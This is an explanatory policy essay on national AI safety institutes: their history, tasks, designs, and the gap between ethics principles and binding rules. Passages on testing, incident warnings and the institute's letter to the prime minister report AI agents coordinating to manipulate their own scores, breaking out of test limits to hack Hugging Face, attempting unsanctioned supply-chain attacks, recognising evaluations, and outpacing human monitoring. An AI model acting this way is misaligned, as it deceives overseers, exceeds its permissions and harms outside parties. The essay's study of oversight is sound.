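# Building a National AI Safety Research Institute: Its Tasks, Its Relation to AI Ethics Standards, and the Route to Enforceable Rules

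## What an AI safety institute is, and how principles, standards and laws differ

An AI safety institute is a government body that researches and tests the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and roughly ten governments now have one or something close to it. Their names vary, and some have dropped the word "safety", but their core work is similar. Technical staff run planned tests, called evaluations, on the most capable current models, called frontier models. These tests examine whether a model can break into a computer network, whether it would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and whether a determined user can get it to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The staff then report their findings to ministers, to the company that built the model and, in some cases, to the public.

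*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a useful definition. It found that the British, American and Japanese institutes are all technical bodies inside government, with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI systems and no regulatory powers. Most of a country's remaining AI work falls to other bodies. A regulator can demand documents, order changes to a product and fine a company that refuses, while an institute of this kind can only request documents and changes.

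IAPS divides a safety institute's work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations central to all three. As an example of the research, Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, compared the hacking ability of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with that of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Ministers can use the gap as a rough estimate of how long a country has between a new hacking ability appearing at a leading company and the same ability becoming freely available to everyone.

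Standards work means writing down how to run such tests, and how to build and deploy models safely, so that others can do it the same way. Cooperation means acting as a go-between for government and industry, and for different governments. For instance, the British and American institutes have jointly tested models before release.

### Why governments founded them in 2023

Large AI models acquire their abilities through training on data rather than line-by-line programming, so even their developers learn what they can do mostly by testing them. Testing requires access to the model, a lot of computing power and people with the right skills, and in early 2023 a handful of companies had nearly all of each. A government that wanted to know whether a new model could help someone build a chemical weapon therefore had little choice but to ask the company that was about to sell it.

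The British government chose to hire its own experts. The AI Security Institute says it exists because responsible action requires "technical expertise about AI to be available in the heart of government". *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, described recent advances in AI as "impactful, rapid, and unpredictable". Of these, unpredictability is probably the strongest reason for a standing team of testers. If officials could forecast what the next model could do, an occasional report from outside experts might be enough.

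Governments gave these bodies no powers partly for the sake of speed, since a ministry can set up a research team in months while a new regulator usually needs a statute. Iyer (2024) suggests in *From Safety to Innovation* that the institutes also benefit from being relatively free of bureaucracy, perhaps because they have so little regulatory authority. Companies may also be more candid with a tester that cannot fine them.

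An institute without legal powers depends on the companies whose models it studies. IAPS records three complaints about the early institutes: that they neglect matters such as bias or national competitiveness, that they duplicate existing standards bodies, and that closeness to industry could cause them to lose their impartiality. A government can deal with the first two by dividing the work sensibly. The third is harder because, as Iyer points out, an institute needs good relations with the companies to see their models at all. Iyer also reports the more hopeful view that being part of government gives an institute leverage over an unwilling company. If so, that leverage has no legal threat behind it. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute, the best established of them all, still has no legal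 power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill.

### From a British taskforce to a family of institutes

AI safety institutes began with the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Britain set up in April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies. The government soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. That November, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at an international AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Japan followed in February 2024.

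By October 2024, Iyer counted seven jurisdictions with some version of an institute: these three plus the European Union, Singapore, France and Canada. India was still consulting on the idea. South Korea opened an institute that November. In early 2025, India announced one and France brought its scattered efforts together under one body, INESIA. Australia announced an institute in late 2025.

The EU's AI Office does some of the same technical work as the other institutes but, unlike them, also enforces the EU AI Act, the union's general law on AI. IAPS left it out of the "first wave" for that reason.

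*UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, by Thian, reported that the British technology secretary announced on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The new name came with a shift of focus towards AI-enabled crime and security threats. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, as the government broke up the science and technology ministry that had housed it.

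The American body is on its third name. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, remade the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Then on 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", an event that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) billed as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. American documents now write "SI" where everyone else writes "AI", and they mean ordinary commercial systems by it. (To add to the confusion, Canada's institute also uses the abbreviation CAISI.)

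The British and American rows of the table show those bodies as they stood in late 2026. The other rows show each body as its government set it up, and names or parent bodies may have changed since.

| Country | Name | Parent body | Founded | Legal powers over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office (move announced July 2026) | 2023 | None |
| United States | CAISSI | NIST, Department of Commerce | 2023 | None; voluntary agreements |
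| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | 2024 | None |
| European Union | AI Office | European Commission | 2024 | Yes, under the EU AI Act |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | 2024 | None |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | 2024 | None |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 2024 | None |
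| France | INESIA | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the Directorate General for Enterprise | 2025 | None |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, Ministry of Electronics and IT | 2025 | None |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced 2025 | None |

The column on powers is nearly empty. For example, NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes as "voluntary" both the standards that the American centre helps industry develop and the agreements under which it tests companies' models. The centre's remit also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

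### Principle, guideline, standard, law

An institute's findings can reach companies through four kinds of document, which people often confuse when they argue about AI policy. Car safety illustrates the differences well.

A principle is a statement of how things should be, such as "a car should protect the people inside it in a crash." Almost everyone agrees with that, but it is of little use in deciding whether a particular car is good enough.

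A guideline is advice on how to act on the principle, such as building the front of the car so that it crumples and the cabin does not, or fitting belts that tighten on impact. Engineers can work with this advice, but two of them could follow it in good faith and produce cars that differ greatly in how well they protect people.

A standard turns the advice into a specification that someone can check. For example, when a car hits a solid barrier at 35 miles an hour, the chest of a dummy of a stated size, belted into the front seat, must not compress by more than 63 millimetres. Two laboratories working independently should then reach the same verdict on the same model of car.

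A law adds consequences. It bans the sale of any car that fails the test, and a public authority can order a recall or impose a fine if someone sells one anyway.

In the United States one agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, handles most of this sequence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how the agency runs cars into walls with dummies inside, analyses the data, publishes it and prescribes national standards. Although they are called "standards", Congress made them legally binding in 1966, and a car that fails them can be kept off the market. The agency also uses similar crash tests to award star ratings for buyers, but a dealer may still sell a car with a poor rating.

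Principles, standards and laws differ in how precise they are and how much force they have, and these two qualities can vary independently. Many legal systems enforce a vague duty to take "reasonable care", while following a standard that is exact to the millimetre can be entirely optional. An AI safety institute is well equipped to supply precision because it has the laboratory and the staff, but force has to come from elsewhere.

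AI has instruments of all four kinds, though in unequal numbers. There are many published ethics principles, covering fairness, transparency and respect for human dignity. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, added another on 30 November 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) states it as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The principle is a good one, but it does not settle whether a company retains control over an AI agent that works unattended all night and reports in the morning.

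Guidelines, such as NIST's risk management framework for AI, are also common. Iyer notes that Japan modelled its own guidelines on that framework. NIST also lists a newer CAISSI draft on evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains at a task with a model's help. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. The weakness of all these documents is that a company can ignore them without breaking the law. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that escape human control, notes that ethics guidelines depend on voluntary compliance.

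AI standards in the strict sense, with a procedure and a pass mark, are hard to write because people have not yet agreed on what to measure for most of the risks that worry them. A joint committee of the two main international standards organisations is doing some of this work, and the British institute contributes to it, according to the OECD. Such committees mostly publish voluntary standards.

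Binding rules are requirements that a public authority can enforce by order, fine or refusal of permission. The EU has them in its AI Act, and Britain is moving towards some. In October 2026 the British government said it would explore strengthening its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover AI risks, and it then tabled a clause to the bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, but it is still only a proposal. In the United States, the president asked leading companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and ABC News reported in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. On the scale from principle to law, such a pact is close to a guideline,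 except that the companies have signed it.

Even without legislation, a large buyer can put pressure on companies by refusing to buy their products. According to NIST, the American centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's purchasing, to support the evaluation of AI systems during procurement. A company may then lose a sale over a test result it could otherwise ignore. This pressure applies only to companies that want the contract, and only to the products they offer under it.

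The day before Burnham announced his principle, the AI Security Institute sent him a letter. In a passage that he read out to a parliamentary committee, transcribed by Byrne (2026) in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the institute warned that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. The institute added that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham responded by calling for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. The letter itself did not oblige any company to change anything. The central difficulty with these institutes is that the knowledge they produce binds nobody until something else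 gives it force. Most governments have set up the means to produce this knowledge but have not yet decided what should give it force.

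## Choosing the institute's tasks

Because an institute's findings are not binding by themselves, the first question about any task is who will act on the results. Governments have so far given their institutes six main kinds of work: testing models, researching risks and safeguards, contributing to standards, advising ministers, funding outside research and warning of incidents. These tasks serve different people but require the same scarce specialists, so a small institute probably cannot do all six well.

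### Six tasks and their users

Testing measures what a particular model can do, or what it tends to do when nothing stops it. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a practice computer network called Zero Energy. The network's design had gone through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in, so a model had to find an unintended weakness. Both OpenAI models in the title succeeded. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result describes the models' ability, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

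A developer can use such a result to fix a model before release, security officials can use it to prepare, and customers may want it too. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) cites face recognition as a precedent. Since 2017, NIST has tested programs that developers submit voluntarily and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds, which lets buyers compare brands. Testing needs computing power, skilled staff and above all the model itself, which only the developer can supply. It also needs to be fast. The American institute published its "pre-deployment" evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model on 18 December 2024, thirteen days after OpenAI had released the full version. OpenAI may well have seen the results earlier, but they were not available to customers choosing a model on release day.

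Research on risks and safeguards produces methods and explanations, and its main users are other testers and the safety teams inside companies. Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations, is a good example, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it. Research can also make a dangerous test safe to run. By September 2026, AI systems at several organisations had attacked real outside targets during hacking tests, though their instructions were only to complete the test. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains how its staff studied this behaviour without risking another attack. They used a tool called Petri, in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so nothing the tested model does reaches a real computer. GPT-6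 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack corrupts a piece of software that other people go on to install.)

This kind of work needs uninterrupted time, even when a new model is about to be released. That time is hard to protect because research questions, unlike releases, usually have no set date.

An institute that contributes to standards helps write procedures for company engineers, private testers and, in some countries, regulators. It needs test results to build on and staff willing to serve on committees. The American institute began by gathering a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, according to Brookings. In January 2025 NIST published a second draft of guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models, again for public comment. Consultation on this scale is slow,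 but engineers are more likely to follow a procedure they helped write.

Ministers need advice they can act on and some idea of how far to trust it. Advising them takes few people, but an adviser with no test results or research to draw on can tell them little that isn't already in the news.

Funding outside research buys work from people the institute could never hire, such as professors who want to keep their students and laboratories. The institute and the rest of the field can all use the results. The institute needs money for this task, staff who can judge proposals, and rules about conflicts of interest. Even an experienced funder can have trouble with these rules. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons,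 2026), objected that ARIA's chair meant to keep that post while working for the AI company Anthropic.

Warning of incidents means telling companies and the government's cyber defenders about a failure quickly enough for them to prevent the next one. Onwurah's letter also concerned such a failure. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. Onwurah asked the minister what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate. The task probably has no clear owner, since the chair of the responsible committee had to ask.

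Requiring developers to report incidents would help, but only with those they notice. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the British institute's November letter to the prime minister, about 1,200 agents in the July incident coordinated over five days to manipulate their own scores, and roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of it when Hugging Face reported the break-in. An institute that issues warnings therefore has to hear from victims as well as developers. It should also report its own incidents, as the British institute did when agents misbehaved during its hacking tests.

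### What the first institutes chose

The British, American and Japanese institutes that IAPS studied all had testing, research and standards as core work. None was responsible for all AI matters in its country. Their research was mainly empirical and aimed at particular problems, especially in Britain and the United States, but it included some foundational work and efforts to build up the field.

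The institutes differed most over standards. Japan and the United States took a light-touch approach to developing standardised procedures, whereas the EU's AI Office, which IAPS used as a comparison, sets standards that feed into regulation. The institutes' main asset in cooperation was technical knowledge combined with state backing. A government laboratory can invite rival companies and foreign officials to the same meeting more easily than a company can.

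The three criticisms that IAPS collected have different implications for which tasks an institute should take on. Critics who think the institutes are too specialised want them to cover more, such as fairness or national competitiveness. (Britain did the opposite in 2025 and removed bias from its institute's remit.) Critics who see duplication with existing standards bodies want the institutes to do less. A government cannot satisfy both groups just by changing the institute's size; it has to decide which other body will do the work the institute leaves out. The worry about closeness to industry applies mainly to testing, because testers need favours from the companies, and it applies less to an institute that mostly funds professors.

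IAPS describes its account as a simplified snapshot and not a "timeless prescription". That caution matters for countries thinking of copying the institute model, because most countries cannot expect access to unreleased AI models. Britain and the United States could expect some access because leading AI developers were based there when they founded their institutes.

### A laboratory, a coordinator or a hub

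Britain built a laboratory whose staff test frontier models themselves, often before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the staff with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, and note that the institute has drawn top technical people into government for less than private companies pay. The main advantage of a laboratory is first-hand knowledge. When a British minister asks whether a new model can break into a company network, the person answering may have seen it do so. A laboratory can also keep information confidential, which matters when a company lends it an unreleased model with the safeguards removed. But it is expensive, and it loses much of its purpose if companies stop sharing their models.

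Japan set up its institute as a coordinating body. It is a small secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, linked to a council of ministries and agencies and supported by national research bodies. In September 2024 the institute published guides to evaluating AI systems and to "red teaming", or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Companies can use both guides themselves, so the institute does not have to test every product.

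A coordinator is good at spreading one method across a whole government. The ministries responsible for industry, communications and defence can start from the same guide instead of each writing its own, and they already have the contacts, and in some cases the legal powers, that a new institute lacks. But the coordinator depends on staff who work for other agencies, and has to wait if an agency decides that its experts are busy.

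Canada and India each chose a hub that distributes work to researchers elsewhere. When Canada launched its institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years, it divided the research into two streams. CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academics, runs one, and the National Research Council, the federal government's research body, carries out government-directed projects in the other. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a "hub and spoke" institute in January 2025, in which universities and other partners would do the research. The government's IndiaAI Mission had already selected projects at technical institutes on subjects such as reducing bias and making models forget data.

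A hub lets a country use its experts where they already work. That suits Canada, whose universities have some of the world's best-known AI researchers. It probably also suits India, because a single laboratory in Delhi would struggle to check how models behave in all 22 of the country's officially recognised languages. However, academics work to grant and publication timetables, and a company is unlikely to send an unreleased model to a dozen university departments.

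A laboratory, a coordinator and a hub suit different tasks. If a company offers its next model for testing ten days before release, a laboratory can start that day. A coordinator first has to find an agency with the right people and enough computing power, and a hub may have to negotiate a contract with a university. A hub has the best chance of finding out whether chatbots give worse medical advice in Tamil than in English, because the necessary knowledge is scattered and there is no deadline. A government that wants its ministries to stop asking companies for the same safety evidence in different formats needs a coordinator most.

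A country without a frontier developer should therefore be slow to copy the British design. It might do better with a hub or a coordinator and a handful of testers who can check and interpret other countries' results. Britain has made this easier by offering its institute's expertise to other governments, as the Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026. But a government that relies on this expertise has no more access to models than Britain has, and may not learn everything Britain knows.

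### Advice in practice: the letter to the prime minister

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) shows what advice can achieve and how it can go wrong. The British institute's directors sent the letter, which is four pages long (AI Security Institute, 2026), on 29 November 2026, and Burnham read its conclusion to a committee of MPs the next day. According to Byrne's transcript, the directors believe that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but "remain highly uncertain" about this.

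This conclusion rests partly on evidence from the companies and partly on the institute's own tests. According to ai-monitor's summary, OpenAI reported that each of its researchers now directs, on average, almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI models now lead 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated from internal data that such work has made models improve about twice as fast as before.

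Supervision has not kept up. Around 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flags about 100,000 records of their activity, and humans review roughly 50 of those. The institute also tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could do the supervising. Astra missed 19% of another model's known violations, and 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning. It is strange that Astra missed more violations when it had more information. Perhaps the reasoning contained excuses that led it to classify violations as acceptable.

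GPT-6.2 Astra also recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. This weakens the institute's evaluations, because if a model can tell a test from real use, its good behaviour in the test is poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The adviser's inclusion of this figure suggests that the main aim was not to advertise the institute's work.

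The directors also told Burnham that AI's hacking ability was growing faster than before (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). The length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still. Doubling every eight months multiplies task length by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every five months multiplies it by about 5.3. A minister planning cyber defences for 2028 would plan quite differently under the two rates.

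All of this was open to dispute, and the figures on how much work the agents do came from companies with an interest in looking advanced. But the letter gave a busy reader a conclusion, a level of confidence and the main reasons. The institute also published an explainer for a wider audience on the same day as the letter. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

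Some of the caution disappeared within hours. Burnham read out a passage describing it as highly uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement. He then added, in his own words, that this prospect appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed that phrase to the institute. An adviser cannot prevent such mistakes, but publishing the text lets anyone correct them.

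Burnham did use the letter. On 30 November he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said that the G20 agreement he wanted should rest on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. The letter was not the only influence. Burnham told the MPs that he had also drawn on conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, some of which had themselves said that intervention was needed. The week before, a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, apparently carried out with help from AI, had forced services offline. Advice probably works best when a minister already wants to act.

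### How far to widen the remit

Burnham's announcement gave the institute more work. The institute is to offer independent evaluations to AI companies and expertise to other countries. It is also to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency for 2027.

Two weeks earlier, Cavanaugh and Camilleri had proposed a different expansion, in which the institute would support Britain's AI assurance industry, the private firms that test and check AI systems for paying clients. The industry provides 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and the government has calculated that with the right help it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute could maintain Inspect as a common tool, which would save new firms the cost of building their own. It could also help public purchasers specify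 the testing they need, particularly for power, water and other critical services where the government may insist on British testers. An accreditation body could then certify the firms that qualify.

In autumn 2026 the institute lost its early access to new American models for 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see this as a weakness in its current setup, because a body that only does pre-release testing would have little to do if it happened again. Work for the domestic industry could continue whatever Washington or the companies decided. They accept that this work goes beyond the remit of a security research body and would take a deliberate political decision, but they think no other public body is better placed to do it.

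The same two authors warn against overstretching the technical staff, whom they consider the institute's most critical asset. They would rule out making the institute a research funder or putting it in charge of introducing AI into public services. They argue that putting less emphasis on pre-release testing would free up staff for the new work. That was a reasonable hope in mid-November, but it looks much less so after Burnham's offer of more evaluations.

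There is also a reasonable case for giving the institute a narrow remit. Brookings argued in 2025 that the American institute should be dedicated to measuring what frontier models can do and how well developers have reduced specific risks to national security and public safety. Such a remit is easy to explain and staff. It also avoids a conflict of interest that the British proposal could create, because an institute responsible for helping domestic testing firms grow has a reason to be lenient when they do poor work.

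The two halves of the British proposal deserve different answers. Helping public purchasers specify tests is close to what the institute already does, since its staff know what a good test looks like and can write it down once for many buyers. Promoting an industry is a different job, which an economic ministry could do without taking testers away from the laboratory.

### How a bad choice shows

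Producing reports that nobody uses is the easiest failure to miss, because the institute still looks productive. Downloads and press coverage are poor measures of use. A better measure is whether staff can name a decision that a report changed, such as a delayed release, a repaired safeguard or an abandoned purchase. If they cannot name one from a whole year's reports, the institute is probably answering questions that nobody asked. The simplest remedy is to name the intended user before the work begins and ask that person what result would change their mind.

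Companies tend to be the first to notice duplicated work. Two agencies ask for the same model to test for the same danger, or a company receives two sets of guidance that differ slightly and has to choose between them. Some repetition is useful, since a second laboratory may catch an error in the first one's measurement. It is wasteful when neither body knew about the other's work, or when neither will accept the other's results.

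An organisation chart shows which duties have no staff. The institute's website may list incident warnings, for example, when no one has the job of receiving a report on a Saturday night and the evaluators take turns when they have time. Deadlines slip in tasks without a powerful customer, so research usually suffers before testing or advice. A minister can guard against this by attaching a number of posts to each new duty or, if there is no money for them, by stating which existing duty the institute should drop. The standards promised for Miami are an early case to watch. If the institute produces them on time but its tests of new models start to arrive late, the same staff were doing both jobs.

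## Dividing the work between safety research and ethics guidance

Governments and international bodies published ethics guidance on AI years before any of them had a laboratory to test AI systems, and much of that guidance already covers safety. A new institute therefore has to decide which questions to leave to others. Dividing the work by method probably works better than dividing it by subject, which would give the institute hacking and weapons and leave fairness and dignity to someone else. Testers can measure some ethical harms quite easily, and some questions about safety are not questions of measurement.

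### What the guidance asks for

The most influential text is probably the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The G20 drew its own AI principles from it a month after the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted it. Under its five principles, AI should bring widely shared growth and well-being, and the people who build and run it should respect human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. They should also be open about how their systems work, keep them robust, secure and safe, and answer for the results. In 2024 ministers added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. An OECD recommendation has no legal force, though the organisation expects countries that sign up to do their best to follow it.

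UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021, is longer and in places more specific. It contains four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, from gender to health. Some passages are close to rules. For example, it says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that a human should make the final decision when lives are at stake. UNESCO asks states to apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis".

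A recent national example is the South Korean government's *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), or "Republic of Korea AI Ethics Principles". According to Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026), officials began revising the government's 2020 AI ethics standards in December 2025 because generative AI had raised new problems, such as the surveillance of workers and the use of AI in hiring. They collected 153 opinions during the revision. The new text has three values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles. It also gives users responsibilities, such as leaving safeguards in place and reporting malfunctions.

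All three texts include a safety principle, but they differ on how safe AI should be. The OECD asks that systems pose no "unreasonable" risks, including when someone misuses them in a foreseeable way. UNESCO wants unwanted harms "addressed, prevented and eliminated", which, taken literally, means no risk at all. The South Korean government asks for safeguards that match the level of risk. A company that had cut the chance of a serious accident to one in ten thousand a year might meet the OECD's standard but not UNESCO's. None of the three principles gives a numerical limit for acceptable risk.

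They also give dignity very different weight. The OECD's text only lists it among other values. UNESCO makes it the foundation of all human rights and defines it as the "intrinsic and equal worth" of each person. The South Korean government puts it first among its values and explains it as treating people as ends in themselves.

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found similar disagreements on a much larger scale in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). They collected 84 documents from companies, governments, universities and other bodies and sorted the contents into eleven themes. No theme appeared in all 84. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Responsibility and "non-maleficence" (avoiding harm) each appeared in 60, and privacy in 47. Only 13 documents mentioned dignity and six mentioned solidarity. Documents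 that used the same word still differed on what it meant, why it mattered and who should act on it.

The search covered only a handful of European languages, which may partly explain why it found nothing issued by an African or South American country on its own. A count of mentions also gives a passing reference the same weight as a whole chapter. But the finding about harm is directly useful to a safety institute. The documents' warnings against harm mostly referred to discrimination, invasion of privacy or bodily injury. A tester who reads "AI should do no harm" may take it to be about pathogens when its writer had in mind a hiring program that rejects women.

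### Four differences

| | Ethics guidance | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How should people build and use AI, and whose interests count? | What can this model do, and what does it tend to do? |
| Method | Argument, consultation and negotiation over wording | Planned tests, repeated where possible |
| Result | A list of values and principles, meant to last for years | A measurement of one model at one time |
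| Who can say that someone violated it | Anyone can allege it, but nobody has the authority to decide | Anyone with the model and the equipment can check the measurement, but someone else must first have said which result is unacceptable |

Ethics principles stay current longer than test results, and this affects how each side works. The OECD convened more than 50 experts four times over about six months, which was time well spent because its five principles have needed only moderate revision since. An institute that consulted for six months before each test would publish its results after the developer had replaced the model.

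Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, and a patients' group calls the system unfair. The hospital replies that it is equally accurate for everyone. With only a set of principles to go by, the two sides could argue indefinitely. A test could show that the system misses 4% of serious cases among men and 9% among women. That result would settle the argument about accuracy, but it wouldn't show that the hospital had broken a rule unless someone had already decided how large a gap is too large.

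The useful evidence about the hospital's fairness problem came from a test, although most people would file fairness under ethics. NIST's face recognition tests also provide evidence about fairness. Before such testing starts, someone must also decide whether "fair" means that the system misses equally few serious cases in both groups or that it raises equally few false alarms, because a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. After that decision, measuring fairness is ordinary laboratory work.

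### From "AI should be safe" to a duty

Turning a principle into something a company has to do takes five steps. The example below starts from the OECD's wording, that AI should not pose unreasonable risks, and uses invented numbers.

Someone first has to name a harm, because "unreasonable risk" could cover anything from the trivial to the catastrophic. One government might start with criminals who have little skill but use an AI model to break into a hospital's network, shut down its computers and demand a ransom. Another government with the same information might start with chatbots that encourage teenagers to harm themselves. The choice is a judgement about what matters most, and no experiment could prove either government wrong.

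The institute's staff then work out which model capabilities would make this harm more likely. A ransom attack involves getting into the network, spreading through it, locking the files and negotiating the payment. Criminals can already buy software that locks files, and they can make their own threats. So the staff conclude that the missing skill is getting from the open internet to control of the main servers without expert help. This is a technical judgement, and it may be wrong. If most real attacks begin with a convincing phone call to a receptionist, the institute will measure the wrong skill.

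The staff build five practice networks that resemble those of medium-sized hospitals. The model gets four attempts at each, 20 in all, with its safeguards switched off and up to $500 of computing per attempt. The test may exaggerate the danger, because real hospitals have security staff who may notice an intruder and the practice networks have none. It may also understate the danger, because a model that fails with $500 of computing might succeed with $5,000, which a criminal gang could easily afford. And 20 attempts give only a rough idea of the true success rate.

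The model gains control six times out of 20. To judge whether that is too often, the staff estimate that a model this capable would lead 50 more groups to try such attacks each year, and that each group would have a one in 100 chance of shutting down a hospital. On average, that would mean one more hospital shut down every two years. Both estimates are educated guesses, and even exact figures would not show whether this harm outweighs the benefit of a model that also helps hospitals find and repair their own weaknesses. Someone has to set a limit, say five successes in 20, which means deciding how much risk the public should bear. Ministers or a parliament should make that decision, because they have to answer to the patients.

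The last step is to decide who must do what when a model exceeds the threshold. A law could require the developer to block requests for help with hacking and to warn the government's cyber defenders a month before release. Or it could require hospitals to update their systems and give them the money to do so. The choice depends partly on fairness, since the developer profits from the model and the hospital does not. It also depends on what would work, since a duty to block requests achieves little for an open-weight model, whose users can remove the block.

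The institute's staff are experts on only two of these steps, the capability and the test. But all five could easily appear in one report under the institute's name, and readers would then mistake "five in 20" for a scientific finding. An institute can guard against this by publishing the guesses behind any threshold it proposes and stating which official or minister chose the final figure.

### Where the procedure stops

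Part of the work of protecting human dignity can go through the same five steps. In notes attached to its principles, the South Korean government asks developers to design systems that nobody can use to degrade people, citing sexual images made without the subject's consent as an example. An institute can test an image generator with a thousand varied prompts for such images and count how many it produces. A ministry can then set a limit that developers must stay below.

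Other violations of dignity don't work like this. UNESCO's text says that people should "never be objectified" when AI helps to care for children, older people and the ill. In a care home that gives its residents a talking AI companion, a resident with dementia might believe that the companion is her daughter, and the staff might encourage the belief because it keeps her calm. Many people would think this wrong, although some of her relatives might not.

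The harm here can be named, but the next step fails because there is no dangerous capability to look for. The companion can hold a friendly conversation and remember the grandchildren's names. It does the same for the man in the next room, who knows it is a machine and enjoys the company. The wrong, if there is one, lies in how the home treats the woman, so testing the model will not reveal it. A survey of residents would not reveal it either, because she would say she is happy.

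A threshold for violations of dignity would also be odd. Governments accept some risk of a cyberattack because they cannot reduce it to zero, but UNESCO describes dignity as "inviolable", and a rule that allowed the home to deceive up to 2% of its residents would contradict that.

Lawmakers can create a duty without a technical evaluation. They can ban a practice, as UNESCO recommends for social scoring, or give people rights, such as the right to know that they are talking to a machine or to have a human reconsider a decision. Courts and ombudsmen then judge individual cases. If a minister asks the institute to "measure dignity", it should explain that these legal protections don't need an evaluation. It could offer to count abusive images instead, as long as nobody presents the count as a score for dignity in general.

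### Can principles do anything on their own?

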